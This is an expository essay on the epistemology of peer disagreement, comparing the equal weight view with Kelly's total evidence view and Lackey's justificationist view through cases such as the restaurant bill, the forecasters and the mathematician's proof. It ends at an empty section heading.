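# Middle positions on peer disagreement: Kelly's total evidence view and Lackey's justificationist view

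## Splitting a restaurant bill: the question and the two opposed answers

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of what you should believe once you learn that someone else has considered the same question and reached a different answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers as a group did not treat the topic rigorously until the twenty-first century.

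Many disagreements are easy to deal with. If a doctor and a six-year-old both disagree with you about a rash, you defer to the doctor. Disagreements are harder when neither side has a visible advantage. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, first published in 2010, Kelly (2011) describes two attentive jurors who sat through the same trial, and two forecasters who have the same weather data. In each pair, the two are equally confident of opposite answers. Should either of them become less confident?

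Much of the debate starts from an example in Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). You and four friends have finished dinner. You can all see the total, and you agree to tip 20 percent and divide the cost evenly. You do the sum in your head and become confident that each person owes $43. One of your friends does the same and becomes confident that each owes $45. The two of you have done this many times. You usually agree, and when you haven't, she has been right as often as you. Neither of you is especially tired tonight or has drunk more than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual about the sum.

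Christensen thinks it is clear that you should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. Slightly more cautiously, he adds that you should end up considering the two figures about equally likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people have a strong intuition that you should become less confident in your answer, even if it was correct.

### Peers, evidence and equal weight

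The friend in this story is your epistemic peer, someone you have reason to think is as likely as you to be right on the question. Philosophers make this definition stricter in different ways. Kelly adds that peers share the same evidence. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) requires you to think beforehand that, if the two of you end up disagreeing, you are equally likely to be mistaken. You might consider an acquaintance as likely as you to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, and still be 95 percent sure that she would be the one mistaken if she denied it. She would then be your peer in the first sense but not in Elga's, whereas the friend at dinner is your peer in both.

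The total on the bill, the tip and the number of diners are first-order evidence because they bear directly on what each person owes. Her answer of $45 is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about what the first-order evidence supports or how well someone has judged it. In *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, Matheson gives an example that involves no disagreement. A reliable source tells you that butter is healthier than margarine, and then you discover that the source has a large financial stake in butter. You now have less reason to rely on what you heard, even though you have learned nothing new about butter.

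Higher-order evidence can matter even when you have made no mistake. Christensen describes a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that someone earlier gave her a drug that makes 99 percent of people err at such tasks. She ought to have a colleague check the dose, even if it is right and she is among the 1 percent who don't err, because she cannot tell that she is. The friend's answer of $45 has a similar effect. You already knew you could make a mistake, and her answer makes it more probable that you made one tonight.

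How far should you move? On the equal weight view, you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. This is the strongest form of conciliationism, the family of views on which disagreement with a peer generally requires moving towards the peer's opinion. To apply it philosophers use credences, degrees of confidence that run from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), with 0.5 for someone perfectly undecided. In Kelly's illustration an agnostic has a credence of 0.5 that God exists and meets an atheist, a peer, whose credence is 0.1. Each should move to the average:

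(0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3

The same dispute shows why the view needs credences, or numerical degrees of belief. If people could only believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgement, a believer and an atheist could compromise by suspending judgement, but an agnostic and an atheist could not compromise, since no attitude lies between theirs. Kelly also considers two theists and one atheist. If all three suspend judgement, the atheist's opinion has counted for as much as the other two together, and if all three become theists, it seems to have counted for too little. Credences avoid these problems because they can be averaged. If each theist's credence that God exists is 0.9 and the atheist's is 0.1, the average is about 0.63.

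Splitting the difference over the restaurant bill means averaging your credences with your friend's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it does not mean believing that everyone owes $44. If you gave $43 a credence of 0.9 and $45 a credence of 0.04, and your friend did the reverse, each figure now gets 0.47, and $44 remains as unlikely as you both thought it was.

Christensen uses a medical case to argue for moving all the way to the midpoint. You and a colleague must choose between two diagnoses. You put A at 65 percent and B at 35 percent, she has the figures reversed, and long experience has taught you that her judgement is slightly better than yours. He thinks you should treat the patient for B, and would agree if you were the patient. That means you must think B more probable than A, so you have moved more than halfway. If her slight edge takes you past the midpoint,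 it is hard to see why you should stop short of it when neither of you has an edge.

Conciliationists reject the reply "It's $43, so she must have slipped" by appealing to an independence principle, which requires you to judge a peer's reliability without relying on the reasoning under dispute. You may cite the three glasses of wine she has had, but not your own sum. Christensen supports the principle by considering what you would have said before the meal. If asked then who would be more likely to be wrong if the two of you disagreed, you would have said neither. You also knew then that in a disagreement you would have a convincing-looking calculation in your head, so having one now gives you no new reason to favour yourself. He adds that if "the numbers support $43" were a good enough answer to one friend, it would be as good an answer to seventeen expert calculators who all got $45, and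 holding out against them would be plainly irrational.

The principle is easier to motivate than to state. In an interview with Marshall in *Disagreement*, Christensen says he has tried hard to make it precise and still has no version he is happy with.

### The friend who says $450

In a variant of the case, everything else stays the same but your friend announces that each person owes $450. If $43 is right, the whole table owes $215, so her figure for each share is more than twice the total bill. Christensen holds that you need hardly change your mind, allowing only for remote possibilities, such as that someone quietly ordered an obscenely expensive bottle of wine and you also misread the bill. Elga, whose version has $28 against $280, agrees that you should favour your own answer.

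This is awkward for both of them. She is the same friend, with the same record. The natural objection to her answer, that a share can't be bigger than the whole bill, is also your reason for disbelieving $450, so using it to discount her opinion seems to violate independence.

Christensen uses a lottery to reject the idea that you may dismiss her because you are much surer than you were about $43. Each of a million tickets is printed with three six-digit numbers, and their sum is the number entered in the draw. You are 99.9999 percent sure that your friend's ticket has lost. You add up her numbers, check the newspaper and find no match. Then she adds them up and says that she has won. Unless she is joking, your confidence should fall a long way, even though it started out higher than anyone's confidence in a restaurant sum. Both of you relied on mental addition, one of you has added wrongly,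 and you have no reason to think it was her.

In the $450 case, you have done the addition and also run the common-sense check that schoolchildren learn, which is much less prone to error than mental arithmetic. Your friend almost certainly skipped it. If you had come up with $450 yourself and then run the check, you would have rejected your answer. So her error is the better explanation of the disagreement. On Christensen's account, this conclusion respects independence because you rely on a fact about your reasoning, that it is of a very reliable kind and hers apparently is not, rather than on the reasoning itself.

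He expects some readers to suspect that this is a disguised way of using the same reason twice, and he answers with another case. You and a friend both have the rare ability to simply "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime, and you are both extremely accurate but very occasionally wrong. You see that a number is prime, and she sees that it isn't. It still looks prime to you, as plainly as $450 looks absurd, but you should become less confident that it is prime.

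Elga gets the same verdict on the absurd bill by stating the equal weight view more exactly, as a rule about probabilities:

new probability that you are right = prior probability that you would be right, given a disagreement in these circumstances

"Prior" here means setting aside your reasoning on the disputed question. Suppose that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and that you were 80 percent confident she would be the mistaken one if you disagreed on a hot day. When you do disagree on a hot day, you should be 80 percent confident that she is mistaken. At the restaurant, the relevant circumstance is that her answer strikes you as insane. Before dinner you would presumably have said that, if her answer struck you that way, you would probably be the one who was right, so even by this rule you should now think that you probably are.

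It need not always do so. If she finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has had to back down in about half of such past standoffs, Elga accepts that you are each equally likely to be right. He also insists on describing the circumstances coarsely. The description can include how much coffee each of you has drunk and how absurd each finds the other's figure, but not the steps of your calculation, because you would then have to redo the sum to find the "prior" probability.

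Both explanations depend on a fine distinction between using a piece of reasoning and citing a fact about it. The prime-number case shows that a feeling of certainty does not settle a dispute on its own. It does not quite show that the soundness of the reasoning used to check the answer is irrelevant in the $450 case, and Christensen concedes that he can't easily give the friend in that case equally trustworthy reasoning of her own. Kelly sees no need for such an indirect explanation, because he thinks the first-order evidence against $450 overwhelms the friend's opinion.

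### Holding your ground

The steadfast view is that you may often keep your opinion when a peer disagrees. Its defenders can compare the two dinners and ask why, if the facts on the bill entitle you to dismiss a peer's answer of $450, they don't also entitle you to dismiss an answer of $45, at least when you have added correctly.

Most of the view's appeal comes from disputes about philosophy, politics and religion. Peter van Inwagen, in a passage that Christensen quotes, says that his political opponents know the arguments as well as he does and are as good at weighing them. He is inclined to conclude that he has "some sort of incommunicable insight" that they lack. In philosophy, he thinks the alternative is to become a sceptic who never declares a winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply, from Richard Feldman, that your opponents may have incommunicable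 insights too, and that you have no reason to think yours is better just because it is yours.

Conciliationists disagree about how much confidence their view requires people to give up. Christensen accepts that philosophers should often be less confident than they are. Elga thinks the loss is smaller, because people who disagree about abortion, for example, usually already disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. If Ann believes that Beth is wrong on most of those questions, she does not regard Beth as a peer about abortion, even setting aside their disagreement about abortion itself. Ann can then keep her conviction, but only by relying on her own judgements about the related questions, which Beth disputes just as firmly.

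One can also defend steadfastness by denying the uniqueness thesis, which says that a body of evidence makes exactly one credence in a given proposition rational. Suppose that you have a credence of 0.7 in some hypothesis and a peer with the same evidence is slightly less confident. Both credences are perfectly reasonable, and each of you knew all along that the other's would be. Kelly thinks neither of you has to change your credence. He concludes that anyone who holds the equal weight view should accept uniqueness, which rules out such cases, and he regards uniqueness as a very strong claim. Whether uniqueness is true matters a good deal when people must weigh one consideration against another, though it matters little in the restaurant case, where the bill determines a single answer.

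Christensen found uniqueness attractive in 2007 but did not think his argument needed it. By his interview with Marshall, he had come to treat the two issues as largely separate, because he thought a peer's dissent casts doubt on your reliability rather than your rationality. Suppose one forecaster predicts rain, another predicts no rain, and an oracle assures them that both predictions were rational. If their records in past disputes are equally good, the one who predicted rain still has reason to be less sure of it. That seems right, and it weakens the link Kelly draws, at least where people can compare their records.

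### What makes a position a middle one

Kelly arranges the possible views along a spectrum, from the equal weight view to the view that in some cases you may reasonably give a peer's opinion no weight at all. One intermediate view is that you should always make the same fixed compromise, leaning somewhat towards your own side. Elga calls this the extra weight view and criticizes it with an argument about track records.

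The two middle positions that appeared in 2010 give a peer's opinion no fixed weight, so you might rightly meet a peer halfway in one dispute and barely move in the next. On Kelly's total evidence view, what you may reasonably believe after a disagreement depends on both the original first-order evidence and the higher-order evidence supplied by the peers' opinions. Lackey presented her justificationist view in *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance* (2008), which became a book chapter in 2010. On her view, whether a disagreement has any force, and how much, depends on how much justified confidence you had in your belief (confidence that your grounds support, as opposed to merely feeling sure) and on what you know about your own condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sides with the conciliationists about $43 and $45 but denies that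 every dispute works like that one.

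## Two people read the same evidence differently: Kelly's total evidence view

Christensen gives the same verdict on the restaurant case no matter which of you added correctly. Kelly's main argument against the equal weight view starts with a case where we know who made the mistake.

You and a peer have the same large body of evidence about some hypothesis. Your credence in it is 0.2 and hers is 0.8. Kelly leaves the hypothesis blank, but suppose it is that it will rain tomorrow, and that you are two forecasters with the same data. On the equal weight view, you should both move to the average:

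(0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5

We can work out what the equal weight view requires without knowing how strongly the data support rain. Kelly then supposes that the data make rain unlikely, that 0.2 is the reasonable credence, and that you hold it because you recognized this. Your colleague has badly overestimated the case for rain. (Kelly grants the uniqueness thesis for the sake of argument, though he thinks it false.) Before you met, only she had reason to change her mind. On the equal weight view, each of you must now move by 0.3, to 0.5.

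Kelly accepts part of this. He agrees that your colleague should lower her credence a lot, as she should have done before you met, and he thinks it plausible that you should raise yours a little. But he denies that you should both move equally far. Your evidence now consists of the data, the fact that you responded to them with 0.2 and the fact that she responded with 0.8. If the answer is 0.5 whatever the data support, only the two opinions count. That would be sensible for an outsider who knew only what two equally good forecasters thought. It might even be sensible for the two of you if you later forgot the data and remembered only your credences. But Kelly sees no reason to treat people who still have the data as if they had lost them.

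Kelly compares the disagreement to discovering that two of your own beliefs contradict each other. If your evidence supports one of them well and the other badly, you can keep the well-supported one instead of giving up both.

Vogel (2023), in *Disagreement and a Functional Equal Weight View*, calls this objection a prominent criticism of the equal weight view. Vogel tries to keep the intuition in favour of compromise while letting the importance of peers' opinions vary between disagreements.

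### Two mistakes that add up to a reasonable belief

In another of Kelly's cases, both forecasters are wrong in the same direction. The data support a credence of 0.3 in rain, but yours is 0.7 and your colleague's is 0.9. You both follow the equal weight view, so you meet at 0.8. You then ask each other for evidence, and you both recite the same data, which count against rain. Neither of you was reasonable to be so confident before this conversation. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both of you, and it would be unreasonable to be any less confident.

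Kelly calls this bootstrapping, because two baseless opinions become rational just because the people who hold them have met. He credits the objection to Aaron Bronfman. Critics more often complain that the equal weight view would leave us with too few confident opinions about politics or religion. That doesn't trouble Kelly, who finds it quite plausible that most of us are too confident about such things. He worries more that the view sometimes makes rational confidence too easy to get.

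A defender could say that a reasonable credence requires both splitting the difference and reading the original evidence correctly. This blocks the bootstrapping, but it causes trouble in the first case, where you and your colleague would both end up at 0.5 on exactly the same evidence and only your 0.5 would be reasonable. Jim Pryor suggested to Kelly that the view might apply only to people who have read their evidence perfectly. You would then have to move towards your colleague's bad reading, but the view wouldn't cover whether she should move towards your good one. Kelly thinks that misreading the evidence shouldn't excuse anyone from taking account of a peer.

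Kelly also applies the objection to a single person. Suppose the reasonable credence is the average of all the opinions you know of, whether there are four or two, and now you know only your own. If you look at the data and arrive at 0.7, the average is 0.7, so that is exactly what you ought to think. If you had arrived at 0.6 or 0.8, that would have been right instead, so you could never misjudge the evidence. Kelly sees no principled point at which a defender could stop before reaching this conclusion. On the equal weight view, people's opinions get weight for their general competence, regardless of how well they judged the evidence this time. If competence is enough when two people disagree, it ought to be enough when one person thinks alone.

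This version is less convincing than the two-person case. The equal weight view is a rule about disagreement (Elga's formulation concerns how likely you are to be right given that you and a peer disagree), so it doesn't apply when nobody has disagreed. Kelly would call this restriction ad hoc, but a dissenting peer gives you a reason to doubt your reading that you didn't have when you were alone.

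His last example in this series is a machine. Imagine that you are an engineer as well as a forecaster, and you build a device that is meant to enter State A whenever rain is coming. Rain follows State A only 70 percent of the time, but your peers' forecasts of rain are about as reliable. The machine's state and a peer's forecast are therefore much the same kind of evidence about tomorrow's weather. Yet on the equal weight view, enough contrary data could outweigh the machine's state but not the peer's forecast. A defender could reply that the machine counts as a peer, but Kelly thinks this is rather desperate, and it wouldn't work for litmus paper, which indicates acid by turning red and has no beliefs about it.

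The machine's state A, however, is one more piece of data for you to weigh, whereas your colleague's forecast is a judgement about how to weigh all the data. The forecast can therefore cast doubt on your weighing in a way that the machine can't.

### The proof that nobody accepts

Kelly rejects the view that whoever has read the evidence correctly may ignore a peer who has not. On that view, you could stay at 0.2, because the data still count and you have already considered everything your colleague could cite in favour of rain, none of which supports her forecast. His reason is the following case.

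You are a mathematician, and you prove a well-known conjecture that nobody previously had good grounds for accepting or rejecting. The proof is sound, you recognize that it is, and you are rightly almost certain that the conjecture is true. Then you show the proof to a colleague you respect, who examines it carefully and declares it unsound. You show it to three more colleagues, making sure that none of them influences the others. They all reject it, and eventually so does every other mathematician.

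Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for you to remain almost certain. Your colleagues' verdicts are misleading, since the proof is sound, but they still count as evidence.

He infers that even the first colleague should have made you slightly less confident. If you could give her verdict no weight, you would leave her office exactly as confident as when you went in, and you would meet the second colleague as if the first conversation had never happened. By the same reasoning, you could ignore his verdict, then the third colleague's, and so on through the whole profession.

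If your colleagues are equally competent and judge independently, dissent can't start to matter only after several of them have dissented. Each dissenting verdict should multiply the odds that your proof is sound by about the same factor. If that factor is 1, even a thousand verdicts leave the odds unchanged. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the factor is one half and you start at 10,000 to 1 in favour of the proof. One dissent lowers the odds to 5,000 to 1, which you would hardly notice, but ten lower them to about 10 to 1. A single dissent can therefore have a small effect on the odds.

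Kelly argues that a peer's mistaken opinion should count against your correct one because you can't tell infallibly which of you is mistaken. When you respond correctly to evidence, you usually have some sense that you have done so, but it isn't perfectly obvious. If you give a peer's dissent no weight, you treat it as certain that the error is hers, and you shouldn't be certain of that even when it is true.

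He compares this to choosing between two job offers while drunk. Even if you weigh up the jobs perfectly, you should be less confident in your choice than if you were sober, although being drunk is not a reason to prefer either job. But some drunken decisions are more rational than others, depending largely on the reasons for and against each job. Similarly, your colleague's verdict should make you less sure of the conjecture without making the proof irrelevant. A sound proof that you recognize as sound is about the strongest evidence you can have, and Kelly thinks one person's failure to appreciate it doesn't easily cancel it out.

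### What Kelly changed his mind about

Kelly had defended a much more steadfast position in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He argued that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence, the mere fact that a peer disagrees does not tend to make it less rational to keep your belief. He already regarded a reasonable person's opinion as higher-order evidence, but he distinguished the claim that the data are good evidence of rain from the claim that it will rain. A colleague's forecast bears on the first claim, but he doubted that it bears on the second when you have the data yourself.

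His main reason was that you would be counting the same evidence twice. Suppose you're undecided, and you learn that your colleague expects rain because of the air pressure and the wind. If you treat her opinion as evidence, your reasons to expect rain are the pressure, the wind and her forecast. Her own reasons are only the pressure and the wind. She doesn't treat her belief as a further reason for itself, because it is simply her assessment of the data, and he thought you shouldn't treat it as a further reason either.

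Kelly compared this to car insurance. An insurer has good reason to consider a driver's age, because teenagers as a group drive more recklessly. If it knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove, it would learn nothing more from her age. In statistical terms, the facts about her driving "screen off" her age. Perhaps the data screen off your colleague's opinion in the same way. Even in 2005 Kelly did not think this argument was decisive, and he had a second one. If you count both opinions and give them equal weight, the hypothesis that the original evidence favoured is still more probable.

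By 2010 Kelly had given up this scepticism and held that higher-order evidence typically does bear on the disputed question. The mathematician's case suggests where the insurance comparison goes wrong. In that comparison, we suppose that the insurer knows how the teenager drives. The mathematician has the whole proof in front of her, but she could be mistaken in judging it sound, and her colleagues' opinions are relevant to whether she is.

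Biro and Lampert disagree. In *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence*, they argue that disagreement with someone who is roughly your equal may give you a reason to re-examine your evidence, but is not evidence against what you believe. That is good advice for the mathematician after the first rejection, but less helpful once she has checked the proof repeatedly, found nothing wrong and still can't convince anyone. Biro and Lampert also report that Feldman, who once argued that peers who disagree should suspend judgement, has moved to the total evidence view.

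### What shifts the balance

On the total evidence view, both the peers' opinions and the first-order evidence count, but Kelly doesn't think there is a general answer to which counts for more. Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Disagreement and Evidential Attenuation*, likewise concludes that there is no general answer to how people should adjust their opinions when peers disagree.

The strength of the first-order evidence makes a large difference to how much a peer's opinion should count. The friend who says $450 is an extreme case, because what you know about the bill far outweighs the friend's opinion.

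At the other extreme, the first-order evidence may be gone. Someone reads out ten three-digit numbers, and you and a friend each keep a running total in your heads without trying to remember the individual numbers. You get 5,863 and she gets 5,883. You have both made about the same number of mistakes in the past. One of you may well have added correctly this time, but Kelly thinks you should split the difference, because the two totals are now all the evidence you have.

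If the person who read out the numbers had written them down, and the two of you went through the list together and still disagreed, Kelly thinks whoever had added correctly could be fairly confident, though such a case is hard to imagine. He admits that it is often unclear how his view applies to calculations, because it is unclear what counts as evidence in mathematics. This is an awkward gap, since the best-known example in the debate is a sum. When your friend says $45 and the bill is still on the table, it is not obvious what the total evidence view implies.

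The number of peers matters too. As more people give their opinions, those opinions make up more of the total evidence and eventually swamp the rest. The total evidence view then gives practically the same results as the equal weight view. Kelly applies this to agreement as well. If a large number of generally reliable people independently commit the same fallacy, it is typically reasonable for them to believe its conclusion once they learn that they agree. So he has no objection in principle to bootstrapping, but he objects that the equal weight view allows it with only two people.

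This seems to conflict with another claim Kelly made in 2005. Hardly any philosophers doubt that other people have minds, but Kelly had argued that the rarity of this doubt has no bearing on whether it is reasonable, which depends on the arguments. If the number of people who hold a view matters, it looks as though the doubt might be unreasonable partly because it is unpopular.

Kelly responds that the number of people who hold an opinion means little unless they reached it independently. He takes an example from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford nearly all accepted the distinction between analytic truths (roughly, those true by virtue of meaning) and synthetic ones, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen did not think this was an accident. If students hold a view because their teacher does, their opinions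 add nothing to the teacher's. The students may still be right, and if the teacher is better at judging the arguments, they may even be right more often than if they had decided for themselves. Hartry Field pointed out to Kelly that opinions can fail to be independent even when people don't influence each other. If you know that two people will always respond to evidence in the same way, their two opinions count as only one piece of evidence.

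This makes it harder to justify agnosticism by pointing to a split among experts. How much harder depends on how independently the experts formed their views, a question Kelly leaves to psychology and sociology.

### Do opposite opinions cancel out?

One step in Kelly's account needs more support than he gives it. In the first forecasting case, your opinion and your colleague's are about equally strong evidence and point in opposite directions. Kelly says that adding them to the data moves the reasonable credence from 0.2 towards 0.5, because "a greater proportion of our total evidence" then supports agnosticism. But you might expect the two opinions to cancel out, which would leave the credence at the 0.2 that the data support.

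If the opinions are simply two more independent pieces of evidence about rain, this is wrong. On the data alone, the odds of rain are 1 to 4. Suppose that one peer's forecast of rain multiplies the odds by 3 and another's forecast of no rain divides them by 3:

1/4 × 3 × 1/3 = 1/4

You are back at a credence of 0.2. A larger share of the evidence is now evenly balanced, but this doesn't weaken the rest. If one witness says a suspect was at the scene and an equally reliable one says he was elsewhere, his fingerprints on the safe are still just as incriminating.

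The same problem affects Kelly's more extreme example, in which infinitely many peers judge a finite body of evidence independently and split evenly. He thinks they should all suspend judgement, even if the evidence itself favours one side. But if opposite opinions simply cancelled, the number of pairs wouldn't matter.

Both of his verdicts make more sense if disagreement makes you less sure what the evidence supports. He explains the job offers the same way, where being drunk doesn't favour either job. If people as capable as you divide evenly over some evidence, then people like you apparently read it no better than chance, and you have little reason to trust your own reading. You should return to the credence you would have had without the evidence, which is 0.5 only if the hypothesis was as likely as not to begin with.

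A simple formula can illustrate the two-person case. Kelly doesn't give one, and this should not be mistaken for part of his view. Suppose that either you or your colleague has read the data correctly, and let w be the confidence you are justified in having that it was you. Then:

credence = w × 0.2 + (1 − w) × 0.8

Kelly holds that the same credence is reasonable for both of you after you meet, since you now have the same total evidence. The value of w therefore also determines how far each of you should move:

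| w | Reasonable credence | You move by | Your colleague moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If w is the weight you give your own view, you ignore your colleague when w is 1, as the mathematician was wrong to do, and give her equal weight when w is 0.5. Kelly's view allows for the values in between.

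Additional independent dissenters lower w. Suppose that w is 0.7 after you have talked to one colleague, and that each further colleague who independently arrives at 0.8 halves the odds that you read the data correctly. After three more of them, w is about 0.23 and your credence should be about 0.66, well past the midpoint. If those three copied the first, w stays at 0.7 and your credence at 0.38.

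The model fails when the data support 0.3 and the two forecasters are at 0.7 and 0.9, because any average of their opinions lies between those two numbers. The total evidence view needs some way for the data to pull the answer below both. Jehle and Fitelson's *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* also gives general reasons to be careful with averaging. It shows that the most obvious ways of making the equal weight view precise are untenable on Bayesian principles, the standard rules for how credences should respond to evidence.

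Conciliationists can also accept unequal weights. In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Stewart Cohen treats the simple average as a special case of a weighted average, in which people who are better or worse than you at judging the question get more or less weight. He agrees that your credence should fit your total evidence, and argues that the equal weight view satisfies this requirement. But he denies that you can give your own opinion extra weight just because you read this particular evidence correctly. So w stays at 0.5 for two forecasters with equally good records.

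## Can the person who read the evidence correctly tell? Objections to Kelly's view

On Kelly's view, a forecaster who has read the data correctly can reasonably stay closer to her original credence than a colleague who has misread the data. But both feel sure of their readings, and neither has a better track record. Critics doubt that the forecaster who is right can make any use of that fact if she can't tell that she is the one who is right.

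### A close finish and two thermometers

Elga and Kelly both discuss a case in which you and a friend with equally good eyesight stand side by side at the finish line of a horse race. It looks to you as though Horse A has won, and to her as though Horse B has. It seems obvious that you should both suspend judgement, as the equal weight view requires.

Kelly agrees, but he thinks his own view has the same result. Your evidence that A won was how the finish looked to you, and your friend's evidence that B won was how it looked to her. Unlike the two forecasters, who had the same data all along, you each gain evidence when you compare notes, and the combined evidence favours neither horse.

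This reply requires a clear line between gaining new evidence and learning how someone has judged evidence you share. Suppose you and your friend look at the same photograph of the finish and still disagree. You share the photograph, but not how it looks to each of you. Perhaps how convincing an argument seems is evidence too. If so, two philosophers who have read the same books still have different evidence. Kelly acknowledges that some theories make the line hard to draw, such as the theory that a person's evidence consists of her own mental states. The more disagreements resemble the race, the less his view differs in practice from the equal weight view.

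The thermometer example is a harder objection for Kelly. You and your friend each have a thermometer, and the two have been equally reliable. Yours reads 68 degrees and hers reads 72. You shouldn't favour 68 just because the thermometer is yours, and Kelly never allows you to favour an opinion just because it is yours. But suppose that your thermometer is working perfectly today and hers is faulty, and you can't tell. You should still treat the two readings alike. Why should it be different when you have read the data correctly and can't tell that you have?

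Kelly first answers that we normally read a thermometer without seeing how it works, whereas peers who have discussed their evidence have examined each other's reasoning. If your colleague gives poor arguments and you recognize them as poor, you have in a sense seen the malfunction happen. He accepts that this isn't enough, because someone could open up both thermometers and still not know which was broken.

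### Recognizing what the evidence supports

Kelly's main answer is that getting the evidence right involves recognizing what it supports. Suppose the data make rain unlikely, and you think rain is unlikely because you recognize this. Recognizing that something is true plausibly involves knowing it, and at the very least requires having justification for believing it. So you have justification for believing both that rain is unlikely and that the data support this conclusion.

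Your colleague, who expects rain, can't have recognized that the data support rain, because they don't. You may therefore have better justification for trusting your reading than she has for trusting hers, even if you both feel equally certain. To deny this, a defender of equal weight would have to hold that recognizing what the evidence supports gives you no more justification than misreading it would. Kelly doubts that, and says nobody has argued for it.

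He also argues that you don't always need separate evidence, such as a good track record, to recognize what your evidence supports. For example, you can recognize that everything you know, taken as a single body of evidence, supports the belief that the sun is larger than the moon. Since that body includes all your evidence, you have no other evidence that could independently confirm that it supports this belief.

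Kelly calls this effect upward epistemic push. Good evidence that it won't rain also helps to justify the belief that it is good evidence, at least for people competent to judge it. Kelly also accepts a downward push. If a colleague's dissent makes you doubt that your data are good evidence, you should become less sure of your forecast. He thinks that people who favour equal weight tend to neglect the upward push.

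### Does the advantage survive the disagreement?

Nobody disputes that the sun is larger than the moon, so the example doesn't show what happens to your recognition once a peer disagrees. Cohen objects here that if recognizing something involves knowing it, you can still recognize that your reading was correct after hearing your colleague's only if you still know that it was. He thinks you plainly don't, because if you did, you could ignore her. And if your advantage came from recognition, he sees no reason to think it remains once the recognition is gone.

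Kelly allows that a peer's dissent might take away your knowledge, but he asks why it should leave you with no better justification than the peer has. The question is fair, because you can lose knowledge without losing all your justification for a belief. However, he doesn't show that you would keep more justification than the peer has. His argument is better at showing that the equal weight view needs a defence on this point than at showing that the view is false.

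Cohen also thinks Kelly makes the wrong comparison. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that you are justified in being 90 percent sure that your thermometer works, and your friend is justified in being only 70 percent sure that hers does. But you might have seen a recent test of her thermometer that she doesn't know about, which justifies you in being 95 percent sure that it works. To favour your own reading, you need a reason to think that your thermometer works better than hers.

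Could studying the data give you such a reason? Cohen agrees that it could reasonably make you more confident that 0.2 is the right credence than that 0.8 is. But your colleague can study the data too and become just as confident of the opposite. You then also disagree about which credence is right, and the same problem recurs at every further level. Kelly would reply that equal confidence doesn't mean equal justification, because bad reasoning can feel like good reasoning. The remaining question is whether better justification entitles you to favour your own side even when it feels no different from worse justification.

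Cohen also has a more formal argument, which assumes that the uniqueness thesis is false, as both he and Kelly believe. There will then be disputes in which you and your colleague have both responded reasonably to the data. Cohen thinks you should split the difference in those disputes, because your two credences can't be equally accurate and you have no reason to think yours is closer to the truth. On Kelly's view, you should not split the difference if your colleague has misread the data, so how far you should move depends on whether she has. But what you should believe depends only on your evidence, and Cohen argues that your evidence doesn't indicate whether she has misread the data.

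Kelly can resist this argument in two ways. First, he thinks that when two reasonable credences are close together, neither person has to change theirs. Second, if upward push exists, your evidence does bear on whether your colleague has misread it. The argument will mainly convince people who already doubt that upward push exists.

### A hundred races without the results

Elga's best-known argument for equal weight is about track records. Suppose you and your friend disagree about a hundred races, and each time you are entitled to be 70 percent confident that you are right. Even without learning the official results, you should expect to have been right about 70 times and be almost certain that you have the better record. Elga thinks it absurd that you could learn this just by comparing your verdicts with hers. It would be like establishing that you have good colour vision by noting that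 the walls that look red to you are, as far as you can see, red.

He calls this bootstrapping, though it differs from the bootstrapping in which two people turn baseless opinions into reasonable ones by meeting. He thinks it is just as absurd when the two of you judge claims on the same evidence, even if you really have judged them better.

Kelly agrees that the argument refutes the extra weight view. On that view, you and your friend could each cite the same hundred races as proof of being the better judge, and even the worse judge would be reasonable to think so. But on Kelly's own view, how confident you should be that a dissenting friend is wrong varies from dispute to dispute, and in some disputes your total evidence will make it more likely that the mistake is yours.

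Suppose that over a long series of disputes, your position nearly always has better support than your friend's, and you think so because you have understood the evidence better than she has. Unlike Elga, Kelly thinks you can reasonably become increasingly confident that you are the better judge, and eventually stop regarding her as a peer.

To show that this isn't absurd, Kelly describes a seminar. At the first meeting another student strikes you as sensible, and you take him to be your peer. Over the semester you often disagree. His arguments and his answers to objections seem weak to you, and by the end you no longer consider him a peer. Kelly thinks this change of mind can be reasonable, especially if your first impression rested on little evidence. It can also be unreasonable, if the student's answers were good and you were too dogmatic to notice. Kelly concedes that it may be very hard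 to tell which has happened, but he thinks the difference still matters.

In the seminar, unlike at the races, you hear the other student's arguments as well as his verdicts. That makes Kelly's conclusion more plausible, but it also gives you evidence that a conciliationist could use. If the student contradicts himself or loses track of the question, you have a reason to doubt his judgement whoever is right. Kelly needs a case where the only sign of poor judgement is that the student rejects arguments you find convincing, and in that case it is less obvious that you should stop treating him as a peer.

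Kelly also argues that a ban on demoting peers conflicts with Elga's claim about abortion. Elga says that Ann need not treat Beth as a peer about abortion, because they disagree about so many related questions. But suppose Ann had first learned about all the moral questions on which they agree, and had accepted Beth as a peer before discovering the disagreements. If she couldn't then demote Beth, what she ought to believe would depend on the order in which she learned the same facts. Elga can avoid this, because his "prior" probabilities don't have to come from an earlier time. Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion and use everything else she knows about Beth, whenever she learned it. That solves the problem of order, but only by letting Ann demote Beth because of their other disagreements.

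David Enoch, another critic of equal weight, is willing to accept some bootstrapping. He thinks we would soon become sceptics if we could never trust our own judgement further than our record warrants. Justin, in *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025), replies that you can trust your judgement in general while taking seriously the evidence of an actual mistake. For example, if two copy-editors count 76 and 70 errors in the same article, at least one of them has miscounted.

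### What Cohen concedes

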